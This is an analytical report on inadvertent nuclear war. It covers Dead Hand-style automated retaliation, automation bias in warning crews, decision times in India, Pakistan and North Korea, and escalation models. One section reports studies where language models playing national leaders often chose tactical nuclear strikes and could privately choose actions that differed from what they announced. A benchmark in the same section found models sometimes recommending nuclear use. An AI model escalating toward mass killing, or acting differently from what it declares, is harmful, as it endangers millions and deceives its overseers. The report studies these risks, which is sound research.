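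Saving time can sometimes raise the risk, even if every human check remains. If a leader has no time to respond to a warning of missiles from a nearby submarine, a false alarm cannot cause a launch before the missiles are due to land. If automation frees two minutes, the leader can order a launch while the evidence is still poor.

### How automated retaliation could lower the risk

Barrett reports an argument from a 1995 book by Bruce Blair that Dead Hand procedures could be less dangerous than a Russian policy of launch on warning. A leader who trusts the system to retaliate after a first strike loses less by waiting. The work described so far, by contrast, treats machines as a threat to the safeguard that a person provides.

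Barrett suggests that the system's main purpose may have been to reassure Soviet generals that retaliation was certain, and so persuade them to accept retaliation as an alternative to striking first or launching on warning. The system could not deter the United States because the Soviet Union kept it secret.

The system also relies on better evidence than a warning satellite does, because it must detect ground shaking near Moscow from an explosion. This requirement rules out almost every kind of false alarm in the historical record, including those caused by sunlight on clouds or a faulty computer chip.

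Whether the total risk falls depends on a comparison. Let R be the expected number of mistaken Russian launches on warning in a crisis without Dead Hand. Let g be the share of these that the system prevents by making leaders readier to wait, and D the expected number of mistaken launches that it causes itself. Dead Hand lowers the risk only if

D < g × R

The 2013 fault tree implies roughly 0.4 mistaken launches per crisis for the two countries together. If Russia accounts for half of these, its rate, R, is 0.2 per crisis. If Dead Hand prevents half of Russia's mistaken launches, it lowers the overall risk as long as it causes fewer than one mistaken launch per 10 crises. That is an easy standard to meet, but if a leader would launch on only 1 in 100 top-level false alarms, R falls to 0.004, and Dead Hand must cause fewer than one mistaken launch per 500 crises to lower the risk.

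The case for Dead Hand is therefore strongest if leaders are likely to panic. If they would nearly always wait even without it, the system removes little risk and adds some of its own.

Blair's argument also depends on the leaders changing their behaviour. If they switch on Dead Hand but remain just as ready to launch on warning, g is zero and the system can only add risk. Barrett says the benefit depends on the leaders' confidence that the system is reliable, which is hard to establish because nobody can test it in a real nuclear attack.

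To reassure leaders, the system has to work even after an attack has destroyed many of its sensors and communication lines. For safety, it also must not misclassify a terrorist bomb, a third country's attack or a network failure as an American strike. These requirements conflict because requiring agreement among more sensors would reduce false triggers but could also keep the system from triggering after a real attack. That risk would give leaders a reason to go back to launch on warning.

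It must also resist tampering. Barrett notes that separating a network from the internet does not fully protect it. In 2008, for example, a foreign intelligence agency got into classified American military systems through an infected flash drive. An attacker who could both fake an explosion and cut the lines would satisfy two gates of the tree at once, and could time the attack for a crisis.

A state could also automate retaliation to frighten an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader's threat to use nuclear weapons is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but that a computer would carry it out regardless of the consequences unless programmed otherwise. A leader who activates an automated system gives up some of the ability to back down, which can make the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that this would be very dangerous and do not recommend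 it.

Blair's argument does not support a coercive system of this kind. Dead Hand waits for a nuclear explosion, but a coercive system might have to respond to a much less distinct event, such as troops crossing a border or an air strike on a certain kind of target, which would increase D. The system would also have to be public to have any effect, and the threat would be less believable if an operator could easily stop the launch. A state that wanted the threat to work would therefore have a reason to remove the last human check in Barrett's tree.

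## Experiments on people and language models in launch decisions

The value of a human check depends on how often a person stops a false alarm, and there are too few historical cases to measure that. The fault tree, for example, relies on an assumption about how readily a leader would launch. Experiments could in principle provide better estimates, because researchers can show the same false warning to hundreds of people and count how many accept it.

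Recent experiments have tested whether people follow a machine's wrong advice, how they react to an automated nuclear threat, and what language models do when they play national leaders. None of the experiments described here tested how a trained crew responds to a rare nuclear warning, so their results need some adjustment before they can be used in a probabilistic model.

### Following a machine's wrong advice

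Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people in a warning centre to act on a false alarm, or to miss an attack because the system gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's good advice in favour of one's own judgement.

Air defence crews have erred both by relying too heavily on automation and by rejecting its correct output. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification software contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected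 the identification and shot the airliner down.

Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while people with a little experience relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among the most experienced.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right about half the time, and participants could then change their answer.

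On the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds with no time limit, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have a good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores only partly accounts for this difference in skill, because each score is based on just five aircraft.

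A modeller needs to know the share of the AI's errors that get past the person for any reason. This is higher than the share of participants who switched to the AI's wrong answer, because others had already made the same mistake and had nothing to switch. If the cadets were as accurate in the main rounds as in practice, 23% of their first answers were wrong. With the 8% who switched, about 31% of the AI's errors would have got past them. The same calculation gives about two-thirds for the public.

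The study's figure for algorithm aversion is harder to use because it probably includes everyone who already had the right answer and kept it. Both groups "rejected" correct AI advice in about 45% of all trials, but the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, which would mean people rejected nine out of ten correct answers.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). That is sensible, but any government that put AI into a nuclear warning system would tell the crews it had been extensively tested.

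### How a check becomes a formality

A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. This is a problem for warning of rare events, because a crew that has seen software correctly dismiss thousands of test launches and reflections has good reason to believe it when it reports an attack. NORAD's crews in the early 1980s, by contrast, saw several alarms a week, all of them false. Reducing false alarms could therefore make officers more likely to believe those that remain.

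The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In a warning centre, the extra work might be a telephone call to the sensor site while the time to decide runs out.

Some people defer to a machine even after forming their own view. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to distinguish simulated enemy fighters from civilians. Participants reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed, although its disagreements were random.

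Some evidence points the other way. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. One said it was "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". This is only mildly reassuring, because a false alarm is an error in intelligence, and an officer could refuse moral guidance from a computer but still believe its report that missiles are on the way.

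A simple calculation shows what deference does to a human check. Suppose that an officer who judges the evidence independently lets through 10% of false alarms. If the officer defers to the machine with probability b, and the machine has endorsed the alarm, the share that gets through is

b + (1 − b) × 0.1

The table applies this to one officer and to three officers in sequence, all of whom must be fooled. The 8% and 18% are roughly the rates from the aircraft task and are used here only to give a sense of scale.

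| Chance that an officer defers | One officer | Three officers who defer independently | Three officers who defer together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 8% | 17% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 18% | 26% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 50% | 55% | 17% | 50% |

The last column shows the case where all three officers trust the same program for the same reason, so the second and third add almost no protection. With an 8% chance of deferring to the program, three checks that would have stopped 99.9% of false alarms stop only 92%. In the simplified fault tree, officers promote 1 false alarm in 76. An 8% chance of deferring to a machine that endorsed every alarm would raise this to about 1 in 11 and multiply the risk in calm periods by seven.

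The Soviet program VRYAN was meant to assess the risk of an American first strike, but the Soviets fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed, so officials who relied on its output would all have shared the same error. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to the war scare over the Able Archer exercise in 1983.

### Reactions to an automated threat

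Schwartz and Horowitz tested their argument that automation makes nuclear threats more believable in three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses recorded before data collection. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile or strike aircraft.

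The table shows how the automated version changed the answers.

| | British public, 2023 (800 people) | British public, 2024 (about 1,060) | Members of Parliament, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Willingness to back down | Up | No significant change | Up: support for defying the threat fell by about 9 points |
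| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | Up more than 13 points | Up | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

Participants in the first version read a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The two later experiments left that sentence out, which made them a harder test.

The politicians were therefore somewhat more willing to give in to an automated threat, although they did not think Russia was much more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public. As for accidents, policymakers may assume that a state would test such a system properly before switching it on. The experiment included only 117 politicians, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

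The last row of the table is the closest to inadvertent war, because it covers a launch when NATO has not crossed the line. But the politicians' estimates of the chance of such a mistake, 26% with Putin in control and 28% with the machine, are opinions, and none of them had data on how often Russian software would misread an aircraft. The results are better evidence about whether a state might automate its launch decisions. A government that expects automation to make its opponents back down has a reason to adopt it, and the politicians' answers suggest that this reason is real but modest.

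### Language models playing national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study at King's College London, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

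At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Models reached that level three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, a random accident rule raised GPT-5.2's less extreme nuclear action to the maximum. Under this rule, any nuclear-level action, even a threat, had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the model intended. Payne counts accidental escalations to the highest level as all-out war, so the 95% may also include some tactical strikes that no model chose.

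The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models saw descriptions of the actions without their numerical values, but they could see who was gaining ground. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

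One scenario comes fairly close to inadvertent war. Its prompt told the players that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. A leader in a false alarm would have similar fears. But the prompt also called the evidence credible and gave no way to check it, so the game tested only what a model does once it accepts a warning.

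The most useful result for modellers is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne concedes that the two sets of games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. In the deadline formula, the chance of launching on an unresolved alarm, q, does not depend on how much time the leader has had. If q rises when time is short, cutting the decision time is more dangerous than the formula implies.

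### A lower rate in single questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 151 scenarios written by experts. It varied the wording and the country that the model was advising, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

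Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because Payne counted games rather than individual choices, and an average game contained about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. A chance of about 9% per choice would produce 95%. The remaining difference probably reflects the game's incentives and how one side's escalation provokes the other's. Both studies included GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot fully explain the gap.

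The models in the benchmark also often changed their answers between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows random variation, and one that allows less might have produced more agreement. With this setting, one successful test is weak evidence of how a model will answer the next time.

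Averaged across the models, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons was also higher when the model advised North Korea (31%) than when it advised the United States (10%). Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share for three of the eight models, by up to 8 percentage points.

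Neither study had people answer the same questions as the models, so it is unclear whether the models are unusually aggressive. People can also be quick to escalate in games. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games with military officers, officials and academics, in which some groups held an effective cyber weapon against the opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack. No leader has launched one in a real crisis since 1945, which suggests that games make nuclear use look more likely than it is, whether the players are people or models.

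### Whether the games matter for real command systems

AI Frontiers objects that such simulations assume a leader who either asks an AI whether to launch or has already handed it the decision. It describes both as very unlikely under any form of government, because political leaders are confident in their own judgement. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

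Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial. The games are meant to help researchers explore how crises develop, once they know where the models reason like people and where they do not. The games also give some warning of how AI might behave in support roles such as assessing escalation. Jensen and colleagues similarly argue that language models could shape the assessments and options that reach a leader.

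This reply only partly answers the objection. A president who would never consult a chatbot might still read a summary that a staff officer drafted with one, so the models' tendencies could matter. But both studies measured only what a model recommends. To estimate the effect on a launch decision, researchers would also have to measure how much the recommendation influences the people who receive it. The aircraft experiments suggest that this influence varies greatly with training and task difficulty.

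### What a better experiment would need

The automation-bias experiments support the claim that a machine's verdict can raise the share of false alarms that get past a human check, and that several people can fail together, but they give no value that a modeller could safely use for a warning crew. The language-model studies suggest that q may depend on the time available. They would help estimate q only for a state that put a similar model in charge, and only for the exact version and instructions it used. None of the experiments measures how often false alarms occur or how long officers take to resolve them.

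A suitable experiment would use serving warning officers in a simulator. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing non-commissioned officers and people later in their careers, as well as teams. Half the crews would see only the sensor data, and half would also see an AI's verdict. A few scenarios would have to simulate real attacks, because otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by dismissing every warning.

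Alarms would also have to be rare, since people who expect one every few minutes are unlikely to behave like a crew on a quiet night shift. Rare alarms would make the experiment long. To show with 95% confidence that crews let through fewer than 1% of false alarms, researchers would need about 300 false alarms with no failures. At one false alarm every 20 shifts, that would take 6,000 shifts. Measuring the effect of the AI would be easier. If its verdict raised the share of false alarms that got through from 10% to 30%, about 60 false alarms in each group would usually be enough to detect the change.

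The time limits should match real decision times, from about 3 minutes for a submarine missile to 20 for a land-based one. Researchers could then record how long each alarm stayed open and replace the 3.5-minute guess in the deadline model with a measured distribution. Putting several officers in sequence would show whether their mistakes coincide.

Extending this to the leader would be hard because participants in a simulator know that nobody will die. The obvious way to remove that knowledge is an unannounced test on the live warning system, which would deliberately recreate the false alarm of November 1979.

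## What the models imply for weaker nuclear states

The main quantitative models describe the United States and Russia. They take their alarm counts from NORAD, their decision times from long-range and submarine missiles, and their crises from the Cold War. Any figure for North Korea, Pakistan or India is therefore an extrapolation. Yet a state whose forces or leaders might not survive a stronger opponent's first strike has more reason than either superpower to launch quickly or to arrange its retaliation in advance.

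### Early warning in South Asia

The closest technical study is *Early Warning in South Asia* (2003), in which the physicists Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana calculated how much time a warning system could give leaders in India or Pakistan.

The Pakistani air base at Sargodha is 581 km from New Delhi, about 7% of the distance that an American or Russian intercontinental missile typically covers. Flight time shrinks less than distance, because a missile aimed at a nearer target also flies more slowly. If each missile flies at the lowest speed that will carry it to its target, the time grows roughly with the square root of the distance. A trip 7% as long therefore takes about a quarter of the time, or 8 minutes instead of 30. The longest route considered, from near Karachi to the southern tip of India, takes 13 minutes.

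An attacker who wanted surprise could fire a longer-range missile on a flatter path, so that it covered 600 km in about 300 seconds. The table shows what a warning system could do in that time.

| Event | Time after launch |
|---|---|
| The missile clears the clouds, where a satellite could detect it | 30–60 seconds |
| A radar at Ambala, an Indian air base, detects it | about 87 seconds |
| The radar has tracked it long enough to establish its course | about 110 seconds |
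| The missile hits New Delhi | about 300 seconds |

The radar in this calculation resembles Green Pine, an Israeli system that India had bought. It can't detect the missile earlier because the launch site is below its horizon. A satellite would give at most one more minute of warning than the radar, whereas the superpowers' satellites gave several more. Neither India nor Pakistan had warning satellites in 2003.

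That leaves a little over three minutes to assess the warning, reach the leaders, decide and launch. Mian and colleagues cite Bruce Blair's reconstruction, in which the United States needs about two minutes to issue a launch order and three more to fire its land-based missiles. An Indian or Pakistani force working at the same speed would have no time to decide. Mian and colleagues concluded that any response would have to be "predetermined and automatic".

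A state could decide in advance to ride out an attack, in which case the warning would play no part in its decision, or to launch on warning. Mian and colleagues expected that launching on warning would create a greater danger of accidental war than the superpowers had faced, but they did not calculate a probability.

The 20 seconds or so of tracking are worth keeping, however tight the schedule. In a textbook example, a radar set to detect 90% of targets produces a false alarm from electronic noise about once in 10 million decisions. The hypothetical radar scans the sky every four seconds, or about 8 million times a year, so even one decision per scan would produce nearly one false alarm a year. Each scan involves many decisions, because the beam covers many separate patches of sky. Tracking for 20 seconds eliminates nearly all these alarms, since the noise would have to resemble a moving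 missile on about five scans in a row. The remaining alarms would come mostly from real objects, such as flocks of birds, and from faulty computers.

Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004) proposed in a newspaper article, *When early warning is no warning*, that India and Pakistan agree not to install early warning systems. A reader had objected that India would be "taken unawares" without one. They replied that a warning is useless if nobody has time to check it.

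A warning could still activate missile defences, which don't need a political decision. According to Scientific American, India's defence research organisation said its planned shield would destroy a missile three minutes after radar detected it. On the flat path, that would be about half a minute before impact, so the interceptors would have to launch almost immediately. Mian and colleagues warned that the other country's warning system might be unable to tell interceptors from a nuclear attack. India's false alarm could then cause one in Pakistan, even if India had launched no nuclear weapons.

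### India and Pakistan since 2003

More recent estimates of flight times are similar. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and an Indian Pralay would reach Islamabad in less than six. It considers a warning extremely unlikely to reach either prime minister before the missile arrives.

Other weapons may leave even less time. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* puts a supersonic missile's flight time at two to five minutes. It adds that Pakistan's sea-based missiles make the launch point uncertain and that missiles with several warheads make an attack harder to interpret. In the deadline formula, shorter flights reduce the decision time, and this ambiguity increases the time officers need to resolve an alarm. Some of the supersonic missiles can carry either conventional or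 nuclear warheads, so officers could track one correctly and still misjudge its warhead.

Indian companies are working on detecting missiles from space. In an interview with The Week (2026), the head of one, Digantara, said that India's interceptions in its 2025 conflict with Pakistan relied on radar and came only as the missiles re-entered the atmosphere. He argued that earlier detection makes restraint more likely. He has a commercial interest in this claim, and a minute of extra warning leaves too little time for the deliberation that produces restraint. A satellite could help more by providing a second, independent kind of evidence. Mian and colleagues accepted this, but warned that a shared fault could cause both sensors to fail and that leaders might trust the combined system too much.

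Less is known about alert practice. Analysts have long believed that India and Pakistan keep most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. Pakistan had published no formal nuclear doctrine by 2003, but three senior Pakistani figures wrote in 1999 that a high state of alert would become more necessary as India deployed its weapons. India's government said in 2003 that it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation, so an attack on its leaders would, in principle, pass the decision to others.

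### North Korea's rules for launch

North Korea's public rule is much more explicit. Article 3 of its 2022 law on nuclear forces requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if enemy attacks endanger the command system for those forces. This clause was in the original law, although Fox News and The News reported it as new in 2026.

North Korea's parliament revised the constitution in March 2026, South Korea released a copy in May, and North Korea posted the official text in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). Article 89 now gives Kim Jong Un command of the nuclear forces as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, and allows him to delegate authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation.

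The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) calls the amendment North Korea's first mention of delegation. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly probable that the amendment only makes existing plans public, since the 2022 law already provided for delegated authority. If so, the amendment is not evidence that the risk rose in 2026.

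Neither text establishes that a machine would make the decision. "Automatically" could mean by computer, or by officers who carry out a prepared plan without waiting for a new order. The provision for delegation to a command organisation fits the second reading better.

The likely motive is fear of an attack on North Korea's leadership. South Korea openly plans precision strikes on North Korean missile launchers and decision-makers. The historian Andrei Lankov told The News that American and Israeli strikes on Iran's leaders were a "wake-up call" for North Korea.

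Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons. The country has also rehearsed tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean ports, airbases and command posts. Han thinks these drills show that North Korea is proficient at authenticating orders and handling warheads in wartime, which suggests that its crews are preparing to act quickly.

North Korea has no known missile-warning satellites, and little is publicly known about what its radars can detect. By the square-root rule, a missile would take only about five and a half minutes to travel 200 km, roughly the distance from Seoul to Pyongyang.

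It is also hard to say how often North Korea is in crisis. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that a landmine wounded three South Korean soldiers in the border zone in September 2026. In October, North Korea tested an intermediate-range missile in response to a South Korean missile test. Russian state media reported that in late November Kim said he would treat any attempt to deny the country's nuclear status as a declaration of war (Aleshin, 2026, *Ким Чен Ын приравнял посягательство на ядерный статус КНДР к объявлению войны*). Taken literally, this threat would cover much ordinary diplomacy. A modeller could reasonably conclude that North Korea was in crisis for several months of 2026 or not at all.

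### An illustrative calculation

The deadline formula can show how much a short decision time and an automated launch would each matter. The figures below are an illustration, not an estimate for any country. For alarms during crises,

mistaken launches per year = r × c × exp(−w/y) × q

where c is the share of time in crisis and the other letters mean the same as before.

The example uses NORAD's average of 143 alarms a year (r) and Sennott's guess of 3.5 minutes to resolve one (y). It assumes a 22-day crisis every 50 years, which puts the state in crisis 0.12% of the time. The best guess for decision time (w) is 16 minutes if Russia has a launch-on-warning policy and faces land-based missiles, and 2 minutes represents a state with a nuclear-armed neighbour. A machine launches on every unresolved alarm, so q is 1.

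| Who decides | Decision time | Mistaken launches a year | Annual chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader who launches half the time | 16 minutes | 0.0009 | 0.09% |
| Leader who launches half the time | 2 minutes | 0.048 | 1.8% |
| Leader who launches 1 time in 100 | 16 minutes | 0.00002 | 0.002% |
| Leader who launches 1 time in 100 | 2 minutes | 0.001 | 0.09% |
| Machine | 16 minutes | 0.0018 | 0.17% |
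| Machine | 2 minutes | 0.097 | 2.0% |

Cutting the decision time from 16 minutes to 2 multiplies the expected number of mistaken launches by about 55, whether a leader or a machine decides. Replacing the leader with a machine that launches on every unresolved alarm doubles the expected number if the leader would have launched on half of those alarms, and multiplies it by 100 if the leader would have launched on 1 in 100. Automation therefore adds more risk than the shorter decision time if the leader would launch on fewer than about 1 in 55 unresolved alarms.

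The values in the last column rise less steeply because one mistaken launch is enough to start a war. With 2 minutes to decide and a leader who launches half the time, a crisis would produce an average of 2.4 mistaken launches and a 91% chance of at least one. The annual chance of war can't exceed the annual chance of a crisis, which is 2% here. The chance of war therefore rises by a factor of 21 instead of 55, and automation then adds very little.

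The two changes are likely to come together, because a short decision time is a reason to automate. If a state's decision time fell from 16 minutes to 2 and a machine took over the launch decision from a cautious leader, its annual risk would rise from 0.002% to 2%.

The next table keeps the 2-minute decision time and the 22-day crises but varies the other inputs.

| Crisis frequency | 143 alarms a year, leader launches half the time | 14 alarms, half the time | 143 alarms, 1 time in 100 | 14 alarms, 1 time in 100 |
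|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 50 years | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| One in 10 years | 8.7% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| One in 5 years | 17% | 4.1% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

A crisis every five years is plausible for India and Pakistan. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* discusses two, in 2019 and 2025, and compares the pressure on Pakistani leaders during India's 2025 missile strikes with the minutes American commanders could have had during the Cuban missile crisis. The risk is lower if such crises usually last less than 22 days.

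The 17% figure is much too high for the past. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and at 17% a year they would have had less than a 1% chance of avoiding a mistaken launch in the 28 years since. But neither country is known to have had warning satellites or a launch-on-warning policy during that time, so their record is much weaker evidence about what would happen if they adopted them.

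### Adding several states together

When the risks are small and independent, the combined risk is close to their sum. If three states each have a 0.4% annual chance of a mistaken launch, the combined risk is about 1.2% a year, or 45% over 50 years. If one state's annual risk is 1.8% and the other two have risks of 0.09% each, the first accounts for about nine-tenths of the combined risk, so perfect safeguards in the other two would reduce it by less than a tenth.

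The risks for India and Pakistan are not independent, because a crisis for one is usually a crisis for the other. With 14 alarms a year and leaders who launch half the time, each has a 21% chance of a mistaken launch during a crisis. The chance that at least one of them launches is 38%, slightly less than the 42% found by adding the two risks. Adding overstates the combined risk more as the individual risks grow. It also omits the possibility that one side's reaction to a false alarm sets off an alarm on the other side, which would raise the total.

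### Alarms from lost contact

The illustration assumes that a weaker state has the same kinds of alarm as NORAD but less time to resolve them. A state without warning satellites would have no alarms from sunlight reflecting off clouds, and probably fewer alarms overall. It may instead depend on signs that an attack has already happened, such as explosions or a loss of contact with its leaders.

North Korea's law appears to work this way. Dead Hand also required signs of a nuclear explosion, but the North Korean clause requires only that an attack endanger the command system. Conventional bombing could do that, and officers might mistake a power cut or a cyberattack for it.

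The decision time does not appear in a model of this trigger, because there are no incoming missiles to set a deadline. The important question is how long officers wait for the link to come back. If outages last z minutes on average and officers wait h minutes before launching, the share of outages that outlast their patience is

exp(−h/z)

by the same reasoning as for unresolved alarms. With outages that average 10 minutes, a wait of an hour leaves 0.2% of them, and a wait of 10 minutes leaves 37%. Officers who obeyed the word "immediately" would act on all of them.

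A state can choose how long its officers wait, whereas a missile's flight time is fixed. But waiting exposes the launchers to further attack, and it helps little if the outage is long. The Institute for the Study of War notes that mobile forces that move to remote areas may lose contact with central command during an escalation. If conventional strikes destroyed the communication lines, contact might not return for days, and officers would have no quick way to learn whether their leaders were alive.

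Some of these launches would fall outside the definition of inadvertent war. If South Korea had really tried to kill Kim with conventional missiles, a nuclear response would be escalation rather than a mistake about whether an attack was happening. A launch would be inadvertent if officers wrongly took the silence as a sign of a nuclear attack.

### Stored warheads and delegated authority

A state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles and needs hours to assemble them cannot launch within minutes of an alarm. This removes nearly all the risk of a mistaken launch in calm periods. It helps less in a crisis, when the state may assemble its weapons for fear of losing them. If the weapons were ready for only the last quarter of each crisis, the expected number of mistaken launches in the illustration would fall by three-quarters. But an opponent might see the assembly as preparation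 for an attack, and dispersed parts are easier to destroy before the state can use them.

Delegation is another way to ensure retaliation without a machine. An officer with delegated authority can still doubt the evidence and refuse to launch. But the officer may know much less than the leader would, and delegating to several commanders creates more chances for a false alarm to cause a launch. If each commander has a 1 in 100 chance of launching on a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten will launch is nearly 10%. Requiring any two to agree reduces this to about 0.4%, although a commander cut off from the others might be unable to retaliate.

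Delegation also increases the danger of an unauthorised launch, which these formulas leave out. The Institute for the Study of War thinks that Kim must balance his desire for absolute control against the need to retaliate after a pre-emptive strike, and that it is unclear how willing he is to delegate. Under Article 89, authority would pass to one organisation, which 38 North identifies as the Nuclear Forces Command. The calculation above depends on how many individual units would then receive that authority, which is unknown.

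### Counting deterrence

Automated or delegated retaliation might prevent a war by convincing a stronger opponent that a first strike would not stop retaliation. Let S be the annual chance of a first strike without the automated system, g the share of such strikes that the system deters, and A the annual chance of inadvertent war that it adds. The system lowers the total chance of war only if

A < g × S

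Suppose that S is 1% a year and the system deters half of first strikes, which lowers the annual risk by 0.5 percentage points. With 2 minutes to decide and a crisis every 50 years, replacing a leader who launches half the time adds about 0.16 points, so the total risk falls. Replacing a leader who launches 1 time in 100 adds about 1.9 points, so the total risk rises. As with Dead Hand, the case for automation is strongest when leaders are likely to panic.

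The experiments with British politicians suggest that automation makes threats only modestly more effective. North Korea's decision to publish its rule is consistent with an attempt to deter. The Institute for the Study of War says a more secure deterrent could embolden North Korea to be more provocative. In the example, if automation doubled the frequency of crises, it would add about 2.1 points, four times the benefit from deterrence, even when it replaced the leader who launches half the time.

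The sum also gives all wars equal weight. A conventional strike on a few leaders would kill far fewer people than a mistaken nuclear launch, so if a government compared expected deaths instead, the system would have to deter many more such strikes to be worth having.

### From a regional war to a great-power war

A war that began with a weaker state could draw in stronger ones. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, model the direct route as a product of four factors:

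risk of great-power war = rate of regional wars × chance that great powers back opposite sides × chance that their involvement creates pressure to escalate × chance that attempts to calm the situation fail

They judge which way each factor is moving but give no overall probability, and they say the increase in risk may be small. For illustration, if there were one regional war every 10 years and the other factors had chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, great-power war would occur at a rate of 0.1% a year.

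One of their main examples is India and Pakistan, which they say now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, with the United States on one side and China on the other. It is doubtful that this is new, because in the 1971 war, which did not spread, the Soviet Union backed India while the United States and China backed Pakistan.

The dozens of other proxy wars of the Cold War also never led to direct war between the superpowers. If there were 40, the record is compatible at the 95% level with each having had up to a 7% chance of doing so. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger was high and that leaders managed it, helped by reliable communication, time to think and an understanding of each other's red lines. They think AI could weaken these protections by speeding up events and spreading false information, though it could also improve crisis management.

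Part of their evidence for high danger is the popular figure of 1,152 serious false alarms, which is probably a count of Missile Display Conferences. They also cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. The adversary escalated anyway in 41% of them. This supports the claim that regional disputes often escalate, but gives little evidence of how often the great powers then fight each other.

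Kempkey and colleagues also describe an indirect route, in which regional wars damage trust between great powers and make crises between them more likely. In the fault tree for the United States and Russia, crises contribute about half of the mean estimate of 2% a year, so regional wars that doubled the frequency of US-Russian crises would raise the total to about 3%. Regional wars would also increase the number of real missile launches that both countries' warning systems have to assess during those crises.

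The model covers regional wars in general. If one side had already used nuclear weapons, both sides' patrons would probably raise their alert levels, and there is no past case from which to estimate how much more likely a wider war would become.
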